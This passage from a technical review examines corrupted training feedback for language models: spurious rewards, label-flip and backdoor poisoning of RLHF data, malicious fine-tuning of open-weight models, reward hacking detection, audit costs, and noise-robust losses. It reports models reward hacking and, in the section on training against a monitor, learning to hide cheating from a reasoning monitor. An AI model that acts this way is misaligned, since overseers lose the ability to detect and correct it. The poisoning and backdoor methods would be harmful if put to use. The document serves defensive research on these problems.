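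Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so the gain must have come from the training procedure, the model or the test. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far some training updates can change the model. Random updates may then no longer cancel out, and the researchers argue that the remainder strengthens habits the model already has. For the Qwen model, one such habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. However, Gupta and Joshi report that other researchers calculate the bias from clipping to be too small to carry a useful signal.

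A second explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and hypothesises that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This is consistent with the gains disappearing on newer problems, but some researchers have also found such gains in models outside the Qwen family.

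A third group argues that strong models lose less from random rewards because most of the answers rewarded by chance are right anyway. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this by giving two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, one with extra training, the same answers and the same random rewards. The checkpoints still ended up performing differently, so the number of right answers rewarded by chance can't be the whole explanation.

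The dispute is unresolved, partly because the teams used different prompts, settings and models. It still means that a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the feedback was sound.

### Poisoned preference data

The harm from flipped preference labels depends on which labels are flipped as well as how many. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that in a simplified version of DPO, flipping one label shifts the gradient by an amount proportional to the difference between the two outputs' features. An attacker can therefore do more damage by flipping a few labels on pairs with very different outputs than by flipping many on pairs with similar outputs.

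In an early study of this threat, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered malicious annotators whose labels corrupt the reward model and, through it, the policy. The annotators aim to create a backdoor, so that the finished model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, and then complies with harmful requests. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because testers don't know the trigger.

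Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, point out that many such attacks assume access to the whole preference dataset. They consider an attack through the training software instead. Many teams use free RLHF packages, and a tampered package could alter labels only when someone trains on a particular subject, so users working on other subjects would notice nothing.

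Entezami and Naseh tested a case in which a hypothetical user wants to reduce hate speech. Their dataset contained 6,192 comparisons, about a quarter of which a classifier flagged as involving hate speech. They reversed between 25% and 100% of the labels in that quarter, or roughly 6% to 25% of the whole dataset.

The reward models' overall accuracy changed surprisingly little. The accuracy of the model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.74% with clean labels to 63.66% at the lowest level of tampering and 59.08% at the highest. The accuracy of the one based on GPT-2 fell from 66.65% to 65.61% and 63.36%. A drop of one or two points would be easy to mistake for normal variation, especially since the GPT-2 version did slightly better with half of the targeted labels reversed than with a quarter. The scores changed more clearly. On 1,284 texts related to the targeted subject,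 the tampered reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones, although the user had wanted to discourage such texts.

The change carried over into the policy. Entezami and Naseh trained three versions of GPT-2 with PPO and scored their outputs with the clean reward model. Even the lowest level of tampering noticeably shifted the scores, and full tampering generally lowered them, although the pattern differed between models. This is limited evidence about current systems because the largest policy had 762 million parameters and training made only one pass through the data. In addition, no people rated the outputs, and the clean reward model matched the human labels only about two-thirds of the time.

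An audit of the targeted subject could find the reversed labels, whereas in alignment tampering there may be no wrong labels to find.

An attacker can influence training through user ratings without breaking into the company's systems. As Entezami and Naseh recount, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who are ordinary users of a chatbot and can only converse with it. If the company turns conversations into preference data, these users can put chosen words in their prompts to influence what the reward model learns about those words. Annotators receive prompts from the company, but users also write their own, so an attacker can create many examples on a rare subject where there are few honest ratings to outweigh them.

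A developer would also find it hard to tell such a campaign from ordinary opinion. Honest users can favour worse answers too, as OpenAI suspected in the GPT-4o update, so a trend towards such ratings doesn't prove manipulation. The influence of false ratings depends on how heavily the developer weights user ratings against its other signals.

### When the attacker runs the fine-tuning

In the cases above, the developer controls the training, and an error or an outsider corrupts the feedback. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker can run the whole training process. The attacker chooses the reward, and the software trains the model on it as designed. The feedback is correct for the attacker's purposes and is adversarial only from the original developer's point of view.

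The developer's backups don't help once an attacker has downloaded the model's parameters. Restoring a checkpoint changes only the developer's copy, and the developer can't see the attacker's training, stop it or recall the file. Any protection therefore has to be in the parameters before they are released. If the attacker instead uses the developer's fine-tuning service and never receives the parameters, the developer can still inspect the training data and delete the resulting model.

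*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes reward neutralisation, a protection against attackers who fine-tune a released model to produce harmful content. Before release, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with very short refusals that contain no explanation or technical detail. An attacker who rewards harmful content should then find nothing in the outputs to reward. The model learns nothing from a prompt when all its outputs earn the same score, whatever reward the attacker has chosen.

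Cao trained the defence separately for biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 60 to 80 prompts for each, and tested it on 20 new prompts for each. Both standard and defended models then went through 200 steps of malicious reinforcement learning. A separate reward model rated the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 10:

| Model | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
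|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, standard | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral 8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Cao claims that standard models lose their safeguards within 50 steps. The figures support this for Llama and Ministral, but Qwen2.5-7B's score had reached only 2.5 by then. The defended models' scores stayed at or below 2.0 throughout, although two of them rose from almost zero.

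A model can get a low score even when it no longer refuses properly. After 185 steps, one defended model answered a dangerous request with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." The standard model answered the same request with a rambling passage about unstable structures, so the attack had damaged the language of both. Cao does not report testing whether the defended models remained useful for harmless questions, including those about chemistry or computer security, where very short refusals would be a nuisance.

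The experiment covered only two subjects and 200 steps, which is also too little to show that the defence works against any malicious reward. Even a small difference in scores matters because GRPO rescales the advantages by their spread. If three answers score 0 and a fourth scores 0.1, the fourth receives practically the same advantage as if it had scored 10. A single answer that reveals slightly more than the others could therefore give the attack a starting point, and an attacker can keep sampling until the computing budget runs out. The argument from equal scores also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which makes the text in a demonstration more probable even if the model would never have produced it.

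## Measuring whether a training signal can be trusted

Feedback can be consistent and still wrong, so a team that doubts its feedback needs to check it against information from another source. Agreement between labellers and a reward model's accuracy on labels it hasn't seen are easy to measure, but they only show consistency. Labellers who share a bias agree with one another, and a reward model that has learned the bias predicts their next labels well.

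### Why labels can't reveal their own error rate

As before, let p be the probability that people prefer output a to output b, and ε the flip rate. The dataset then names a as the winner with probability

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

Now suppose that people's preferences are the other way round, so that they prefer a with probability 1 − p, and that the flip rate is 1 − ε. The dataset names a with probability

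ε · (1 − p) + (1 − ε) · p,

which is the same number. The share of 0.74 from the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, also results if people prefer a only 10% of the time but 80% of the labels flip. Since this holds for every pair, both explanations give any possible dataset the same probability, and no statistical test can tell them apart, however many labels there are. Under one explanation the labels mostly point to what people want, and under the other they mostly point to the opposite.

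Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected version of DPO rules out the reversed case by assuming that ε is below one half. This is usually reasonable for human labellers, but a software fault like Ziegler and colleagues' sign error violates it. Even when the assumption holds, the labels alone don't determine the flip rate. A share of 0.74 fits both p = 0.8 with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.74 with no flips, so honest disagreement over a close call can look just like a clear preference with noisy labels. The share of wrong labels on comparisons with a known answer gives the flip rate, but somebody has to know the answer without relying on the labels.

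### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They consider a learner that moves between states and receives a reward in each. In fine-tuning, a state corresponds roughly to a prompt together with an output. The proof rests on four premises:

- Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and any assignment of true rewards to states is possible.
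- The learner sees only an observed reward, which depends on the state and its true reward. Any corruption of this kind is possible.
- The learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state.
- The measure of success is worst-case regret, which is the true reward lost, compared with the best possible behaviour, in whichever possible world is least favourable to the learner.

Under these premises, no learner can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst learner imaginable.

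The proof uses the same kind of reversal as the flipped labels. For any world, it constructs a second one by replacing every true reward R\* with 1 − R\* and adjusting the corruption so that all observed rewards stay the same. The learner sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns a total true reward of G over T steps in one world, it earns T − G in the other. Its regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals available, so at least one regret is at least half that gap.

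Suppose two outputs have observed rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. If these rewards are correct, always choosing the output with the higher observed reward loses nothing. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, so the same choice loses 0.7 every time. Choosing at random loses 0.35 on average in both worlds, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

Real developers know more than this learner and can usually rule out most conceivable corruptions, for instance by assuming that only a few states give false rewards. Everitt and colleagues show that this assumption isn't enough for a learner that simply maximises the observed reward because, as in reward hacking, one of those few states may show the highest reward.

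Their solution is to drop the assumption that a state's reward can be observed only from that state. If at most q states give false reports, and more than 2q states report on the same state, most of those reports are true. With q = 3, for example, at least four of seven reports are true, and those four agree with one another. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to give true reports.

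For fine-tuning, this means getting feedback from a second source whose errors have different causes, such as tests that the policy never encounters in training or a specialist who checks the facts. Developers can't work out how often the sources are wrong from their agreement rate alone. Two labellers who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, agree on 82% of clear-cut cases, and so do two who are each wrong 90% of the time. But developers can estimate the flip rate if they have good reason to believe that a specialist is right 95% of the time. If the specialist agrees with the labels on 86% of cases, the flip rate is 10%, whereas a flip rate of 90% would produce only 14% agreement.

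This calculation requires the two sources to make independent errors. When both make the same error, it counts as agreement, so the estimated flip rate is too low. A second group of labellers working from Ziegler and colleagues' instructions would probably have liked copied sentences as much as the original group did.

### Why held-out accuracy misleads

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. These comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so they share its errors. They also contain outputs from an earlier policy. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including kinds that were rare or absent in the test.

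In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the consequences of optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, so that they could observe the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

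The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The change in the gold score closely followed

best-of-N sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode that improvement. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the decline. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs, and the score would return to its starting value at d = 4.

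Gao and colleagues could see the decline only because they had the gold model, whereas a developer sees only the rising proxy reward. The corruption in their experiment was also mild. The proxies erred because they were small or had limited data, not because anyone biased or falsified the gold labels. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model.

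*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy tends to produce. This is possible because accuracy measures only whether the better output scores higher, not by how much.

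A comparison in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how weak a measure held-out accuracy can be. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, compresses each output into a short internal description and learns to discard whatever doesn't help predict people's choices. The table compares it with a standard reward model. Held-out accuracy is measured on comparisons of helpfulness from the same dataset as the training data, and RewardBench is a public benchmark with other kinds of comparisons. In the last column, GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

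| Base model | Held-out accuracy, standard / InfoRM | RewardBench, standard / InfoRM | InfoRM policy won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.6% / 73.7% | 64.9% / 68.7% | 58.5% / 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% / 73.6% | 68.9% / 71.2% | 40.5% / 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% / 73.6% | 70.0% / 72.1% | 75.5% / 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% / 74.4% | 77.3% / 78.5% | 71.1% / 13.4% |

For Mistral and Qwen, the reward model with slightly lower held-out accuracy produced the much better policy. RewardBench ranked the reward models correctly in all four cases, presumably because its comparisons differ more from the training data. However, the size of the gap on RewardBench was a poor predictor of how much the policies would differ. Qwen had the smallest gap on RewardBench but one of the largest gaps between policies.

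Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of automatic checkers. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches medical literature before answering patients' questions. A checker split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or neutral against the evidence found. One checker used a medical language model, a version of which had reached 81.2% accuracy on this task in earlier tests. During training, it labelled at least 97% of claims neutral. Neutral claims added nothing to the reward, so the model being trained received almost no signal to learn from. A small classifier with similar accuracy (84.1%) labelled 54.0% of claims supported.

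Ji and colleagues blame the language model's scoring method, which compares the probabilities it assigns to the three labels. They also found that the software was cutting off the evidence after 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 increased the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%. A test on prepared pairs of claims and evidence would have missed this fault. Ji and colleagues recommend monitoring a checker's verdicts on the policy's own outputs during training. This quickly exposes a checker that always gives the same verdict, although varied verdicts can still be wrong.

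### Disagreement between policy and proxy

Checking every output by hand is too expensive, so several methods try to find the ones most worth checking. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for outputs on which the proxy reward and the policy strongly disagree before reinforcement learning begins. They sample several outputs for a prompt, eight in their main experiments, and give each a conflict score:

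| (r(a) − mean of r) / SD of r − (log π(a | s) − mean of log π) / SD of log π |

The means and standard deviations (SDs) are calculated over the outputs sampled for that prompt. Measuring rewards and log-probabilities in SDs from their means puts them on the same scale. If an output's reward is two SDs above average and its log-probability is one SD below average, its conflict score is 3.

Another measure compares how the policy and the proxy rank a whole set of outputs. It is the number of pairs they rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Four outputs form six pairs, so five matches and one mismatch give (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The value ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

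A conflict between the policy and the proxy reward model can mean that either one is wrong. Liu and colleagues give examples of both from a safety experiment in which the two had learned about different kinds of harm. The policy assigned a fairly high probability to harmful advice on human trafficking, but the reward model had training data on this subject and rightly gave the advice a low score. The reward model had no data on environmental damage, and it gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, to which the policy assigned a low probability. Both conflicts were strong, and determining which model was right required an outside judgement.

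In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues obtained new labels for the prompts with the strongest conflicts, retrained the reward model on them and then trained the policy. They scored the policy with a separate safety model, where lower scores are safer. It averaged −2.90, compared with −0.64 for a policy trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples and 3.92 for one trained without new labels. The new labels came from other reward models or GPT-4o, so the experiment didn't test how well human reviewers would do.

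The strictest threshold for selecting prompts gave the best results, even though it meant that the fewest examples received new labels. Randomly selecting the same number of examples also gave better results as the threshold became stricter, from 2.27 at the loosest to −0.64 at the strictest, so something other than the choice of conflicting examples must have contributed to the gains.

The method also misses mistakes that the policy and the proxy share. Liu and colleagues regard agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong starting model. In Hahm and colleagues' alignment tampering experiments, however, answers containing the unwanted keyword were both common in the policy's outputs and highly rewarded, so they would have produced little conflict.

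Conflict scores are more informative when they use probabilities from a model from before the policy began exploiting the proxy. Under a KL penalty, training pushes log π(a | s) towards log π_ref(a | s) + r(a) / β, up to a constant, so a policy that exploits the proxy agrees with it more and more as training goes on.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Conflict scores use only a reward and a probability. A reward model also represents each output internally as a vector, a list of numbers from which it computes the score. Miao and colleagues use these vectors to look for unusual outputs in four steps:

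- They compute vectors for a set of outputs from the supervised model, which serves as the reference, and for outputs from the policy in training.
- They measure how far each policy output lies from the centre of the reference set, using the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ). Here v is the output's vector, μ the average reference vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference vectors vary in each direction.
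- They flag the output if fewer than 1% of reference outputs would be expected to lie that far out.
- They report the share of flagged outputs, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

The distance accounts for the vectors varying more in some directions than in others. Suppose they had only two uncorrelated components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An output 1 unit from the centre along the first component has d² = 1, which is ordinary, but an output 1 unit away along the second has d² = 100, far above the 1% cutoff of 9.2 for two components.

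In runs with a standard reward model, MOP typically stayed low early on and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues found that the outliers in InfoRM's vectors largely coincided with outputs that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking, across four language models and fifteen datasets. Simpler distance measures did not clearly separate the hacked outputs.

The method works only with InfoRM's vectors. In a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably indicate reward hacking. A team that used another reward model for the policy would therefore have to train InfoRM as well, as Miao and colleagues did in some of their comparisons.

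It is also uncertain how well MOP detects unfamiliar forms of reward hacking. The instructions to GPT-4 described known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so the experiments mainly show that the outliers match those patterns. MOP measures distance from the supervised model's outputs, so a genuine improvement could also count as an outlier, and a fault already common in those outputs wouldn't stand out. False labels can also distort the vectors, because InfoRM uses those labels to learn which features matter.

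### Which warning signs come first

Simple measures of behaviour, such as the length of answers, need no special reward model. Ji and colleagues tracked several of them in a run where GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI, acted as the checker. Their reward was

base reward · (1 + φ) + format penalty,

where φ is the average verdict on the claims in an answer. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. With full confidence, an answer that makes one supported claim gets φ = 1. A fuller answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim gets only 0.5. The policy can therefore gain by writing less.

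The changes appeared in this order:

| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| About 50 | The checker's reward stopped rising |
| About 60 | Answers became much shorter |
| About 110 | The model largely stopped searching for evidence |
| About 140 | Text in other languages began to appear |

The earliest sign was a high, stable reward, which also occurs when training succeeds. The clearer signs appeared after the policy had already changed. None of these changes occurred in a parallel run that used the small classifier as the checker.

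Each of the first three fixes was followed by a new problem. Average answer length had dropped from 394 to 130 characters, so Ji and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers. Length recovered to 216 characters, but the model didn't search at all on 98% of questions. A bonus for searching corrected that, but answers shrank to 141 characters. When the researchers limited the number of turns on easier questions, the model wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, probably because the checker worked in English and was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese answers. An instruction to answer in English stopped this. A team monitoring only answer length would have thought the first fix had solved the problem.

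The order of the signs comes from a single run and may not hold elsewhere. A high share of supported claims isn't a reliable warning sign either. GPT-4o-mini rated 86.1% of claims in the finished model's answers as supported. When Ji and colleagues used the small classifier to train another model, Qwen3-4B, the classifier rated a similar share, 85.3%, as supported, but that model showed no such decline. Some researchers also monitor gradient size for signs of reward hacking.

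### Predicting reward hacking before training

If a team already knows of a loophole and can detect its use, it can try to predict when the policy will start exploiting it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the loophole. The SimHack simulator predicts this step without running the training.

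The researchers used programming problems with two deliberate loopholes. In one setting, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the policy could get full reward by writing its own version that passed any program. In the other, a program needed to pass only the examples visible in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code their answers. The researchers had complete tests for every problem, so they could label each output as correct, hacking or other.

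For each prompt, SimHack stores only the probabilities of these three kinds of output and doesn't model the policy's parameters. At each simulated step, it selects prompts according to the training plan, draws outputs from the stored probabilities, and updates the probabilities for all prompts. It uses real reference runs to estimate how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises the probability of hacking on others. Repeating the simulation produces a range of possible onset times.

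Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and predicted the onset for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight training plans, seven of which differed from the plan used in those runs. On average, the predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of a plan differed from the median of five more runs of that plan by 23.5%, because onset times vary a good deal by chance. SimHack also ranked the plans quite well by onset, with a correlation of 0.85. Both methods had zero error for one plan, possibly because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

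The hacking rate before training poorly predicted when the onset came. A model that rarely exploited the loophole at first could reach the 50% mark sooner than one that exploited it more often. Sampling more outputs per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, since training can reinforce a rare hack only after the policy has produced one. Starting with easy problems also led to an early onset. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions are rarer on the hard problems left for later, so training has fewer of them to reinforce instead of hacks.

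They then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings, and the share of honest, correct solutions before it began was slightly higher. SimHack also estimates which prompts spread hacking most. The prompt it ranked highest was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the policy's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

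The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute only when a team wants to compare more than a few plans. The team also has to sample many outputs from the larger model before training. In the main experiments, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 for each of 992 problems, or about a million in total.

Even when the onset is late, half the outputs eventually exploit the loophole if training continues long enough. SimHack also requires the same set of prompts in the reference runs and a working detector, since it can't predict a hack that the detector misses. The experiments didn't include an adversary who changes the feedback partway through, and the reference runs would give no reason to expect such a change.

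### What an audit costs

All these measures depend at some point on an independent judgement of whether particular outputs or labels are right. In a human audit, trusted people make this judgement by rechecking a random sample. The amount they need to recheck depends on how small an error rate the team needs to detect.

Suppose an error rate of 10% is acceptable and 15% is not. The team wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 10%, and at least an 80% chance of an alarm if it is 15%. The standard approximation for the number of labels is

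n = ( (1.645 · √(0.10 · 0.90) + 0.842 · √(0.15 · 0.85)) / 0.05 )² ≈ 252

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the requirements. The 0.05 in the denominator is the difference in error rates. Because this difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels the team has to check. The team would raise the alarm if it found about 34 or more wrong labels among the 252.

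Rare corruption takes many random checks to detect. If 0.5% of the labels are corrupted, each check has a 0.995 probability of missing them, so the chance that n checks all miss them is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 598. If ordinary mistakes affect another 10% of the labels, the same 598 checks also turn up about 60 of those. A single falsified label among them looks like another mistake, so it takes several to reveal a pattern.

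| Aim of the audit | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| Tell an error rate of 15% from 10% | About 250 |
| Tell an error rate of 12.5% from 10% | About 950 |
| Tell 15% from 10% when the auditors themselves err on 10% of labels | About 600 |
| Draw at least one case of corruption affecting 0.5% of labels, with 95% probability | About 600 |
| Draw at least five such cases, with 95% probability | About 1,800 |

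Auditors' mistakes make it harder to tell different label error rates apart. If auditors err independently on 10% of labels, they dispute 18% of them when the labels' true error rate is 10%, and 22% when it is 15%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, and the random variation around it increases. The team also has to know the auditors' error rate to set the right threshold.

Targeted checks can find false labels with far fewer samples than random checks. In the earlier example, an attacker flips 100 of the 150 labels about one company in a dataset of 10,000, so 1% of all labels are false. A team checking labels at random would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If it checked only labels about that company, it would need three, because two-thirds of them are false. A team that doesn't know the target can check a few labels from every subject, but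 the attacker may have targeted a category the team hasn't thought of, such as prompts that contain a particular phrase.

An audit also covers only the outputs that the team sampled. As training changes the policy, the team has to repeat the audit on new outputs, using a stricter threshold for each test to keep false alarms rare overall.

### When training works against the monitor

If a policy is penalised during training whenever a detector finds reward hacking, the detector becomes part of the proxy reward, and the policy can also gain by exploiting the detector's mistakes. Deng and colleagues give this as one reason for predicting the onset of hacking instead of penalising it. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model could learn to keep cheating while hiding its plans from a monitor that read its reasoning.

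A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 98.9% of the starting policy's outputs are honest answers, 1% are hacks that the monitor detects, and 0.1% are hacks that it misses. Either kind of hack scores 5 points more than an honest answer, but the monitor subtracts 5 points from the hacks it detects. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each kind of output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β).

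| Policy | Honest answers | Detected hacks | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Trained without the monitor, β = 1 | 37.7% | 56.6% | 5.7% |
| Trained with the monitor, β = 1 | 86.2% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Trained with the monitor, β = 0.5 | 4.3% | 0.04% | 95.7% |

At β = 1, the monitor cuts total hacking from 62% to 14% of outputs, but its reports become misleading because it catches only about 6% of the hacks, down from 91%. With a weaker KL penalty, almost every output is a hack and the monitor reports almost none of them. A monitor that missed no hacks would avoid this problem, but the team could not confirm from the monitor's reports that it missed none.

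The same caution applies to results obtained when a detector is part of the training objective. Miao and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, and these policies had very low MOP values. Because the penalty favors low MOP values, they are weak evidence that reward hacking has stopped. The GPT-4 comparisons of answer quality are better evidence, since GPT-4's verdicts were not used in training.

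A team can avoid much of the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of the reward and using it only to stop a run or select outputs for people to inspect. But if the team repeatedly changes the settings and restarts until the monitor flags nothing, it still favours policies whose hacks the monitor misses, though far more slowly than thousands of training steps with the monitor in the reward would.

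## Learning from labels when some are wrong

A team can learn from an audit that about one label in five is wrong without learning which ones. Rechecking the whole dataset is usually too expensive, so the team may keep all the labels and change how the model learns from them. Methods for doing this make different assumptions about the errors, and each can fail badly when its assumption is wrong.

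### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose chance reverses each preference label with probability ε. Let ℓ₊ be the ordinary DPO loss for the honest label and ℓ₋ the loss for its reverse. The team sees only the recorded label, which is honest with probability 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues want a loss that equals ℓ₊ on average over the random flips. One can find it by trying a weighted sum,

A · (loss on the recorded label) + B · (loss on the reversed label)

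If the recorded label is honest, this sum is A · ℓ₊ + B · ℓ₋. If it is flipped, the sum is A · ℓ₋ + B · ℓ₊. For the average to equal ℓ₊, the weights must satisfy

(1 − ε) · A + ε · B = 1

ε · A + (1 − ε) · B = 0

The solution is A = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and B = −ε / (1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) · loss on the recorded label − ε · loss on the reversed label ) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. In the earlier example, output a scored 2 and output b scored 1, which gave a loss of 0.31 for a label in favour of a and 1.31 for a label in favour of b. If the honest label favours a, the corrected loss is −0.02 when that label is kept and 1.65 when it is flipped. The average, 0.8 · (−0.02) + 0.2 · 1.65, is 0.31, which equals the original loss for the honest label. The same correction works for training a reward model.

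The correction holds only on average, and individual labels become noisier. The variance that the flips add to the corrected loss is

ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² · z²,

where z is the difference between the two scores. The first factor grows without limit as ε approaches one half:

| Flip rate ε | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the reversed label | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
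| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that not dividing by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change which policy is best. But it also shrinks the useful part of the gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't make the labels more informative.

A wrong value of ε can do more damage than the extra variance. If the dataset names a as the winner in a share q of comparisons, the corrected loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preference for a is

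(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.74 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives the true preference of 0.9 from the earlier example. If the team wrongly sets ε to 0.3, it gives 1.1, which is too high to be a probability, so training keeps widening the gap between the two outputs. The same happens when a pair has only one label, because q is then 0 or 1. The method therefore relies on the policy treating many similar comparisons alike, so that their errors can cancel.

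Conservative DPO, an earlier and simpler method, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. At ε = 0.2, it stops widening the gap between the two responses for a single label once the policy gives the recorded winner an 80% chance of being preferred. This prevents overconfidence but doesn't recover the true preference. When the recorded share is 0.74, the method settles at 0.64, which is even further from the true share of 0.9.

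Neither method can correct a bias that all labellers share. The corrected loss strengthens the bias, because it moves every recorded preference rate further from 50%. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 74% of the time, a correction for 20% random flips trains the policy as if people preferred the longer answer 90% of the time.

### Giving each comparison its own outlier term

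Bukharin and colleagues don't assume a constant flip rate. Their method, R3M, lets each comparison deviate from the Bradley-Terry model by its own amount δ and charges a price for doing so. For each comparison i, the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ) + λ · |δᵢ|

The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the δ terms. It tends to set most of them to exactly zero, which suits a dataset with few outliers. A smaller λ penalizes nonzero δ terms less, so the method treats more examples as outliers.

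Training alternates between the two unknowns. With the reward model fixed, the best outlier term for a comparison has an exact formula:

δᵢ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0 )

The software then holds δ fixed and takes one gradient step on the reward model. The formula uses only the two scores, which training computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For DPO, the policy's implicit scores replace the reward model's.

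With λ = 0.3, the logarithm is about 0.85. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, a label in favour of a has a score difference of 1, so δ is zero and the label has its normal effect. A label in favour of b has a difference of −1, so δ is 1.85, and the outlier term reduces the strength with which the label shifts the scores from 0.73 to 0.3. R3M in effect caps the strength of every label at λ. A false label still shifts the scores in the wrong direction, but its effect is no stronger than that of many correct labels.

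The error bound for R3M, with its term proportional to s/n, doesn't show that the outlier terms help. The theorem sets the penalty so high that raising any δ adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. Every δ is then zero, which makes the method the same as ordinary reward learning. The evidence for R3M therefore comes from experiments.

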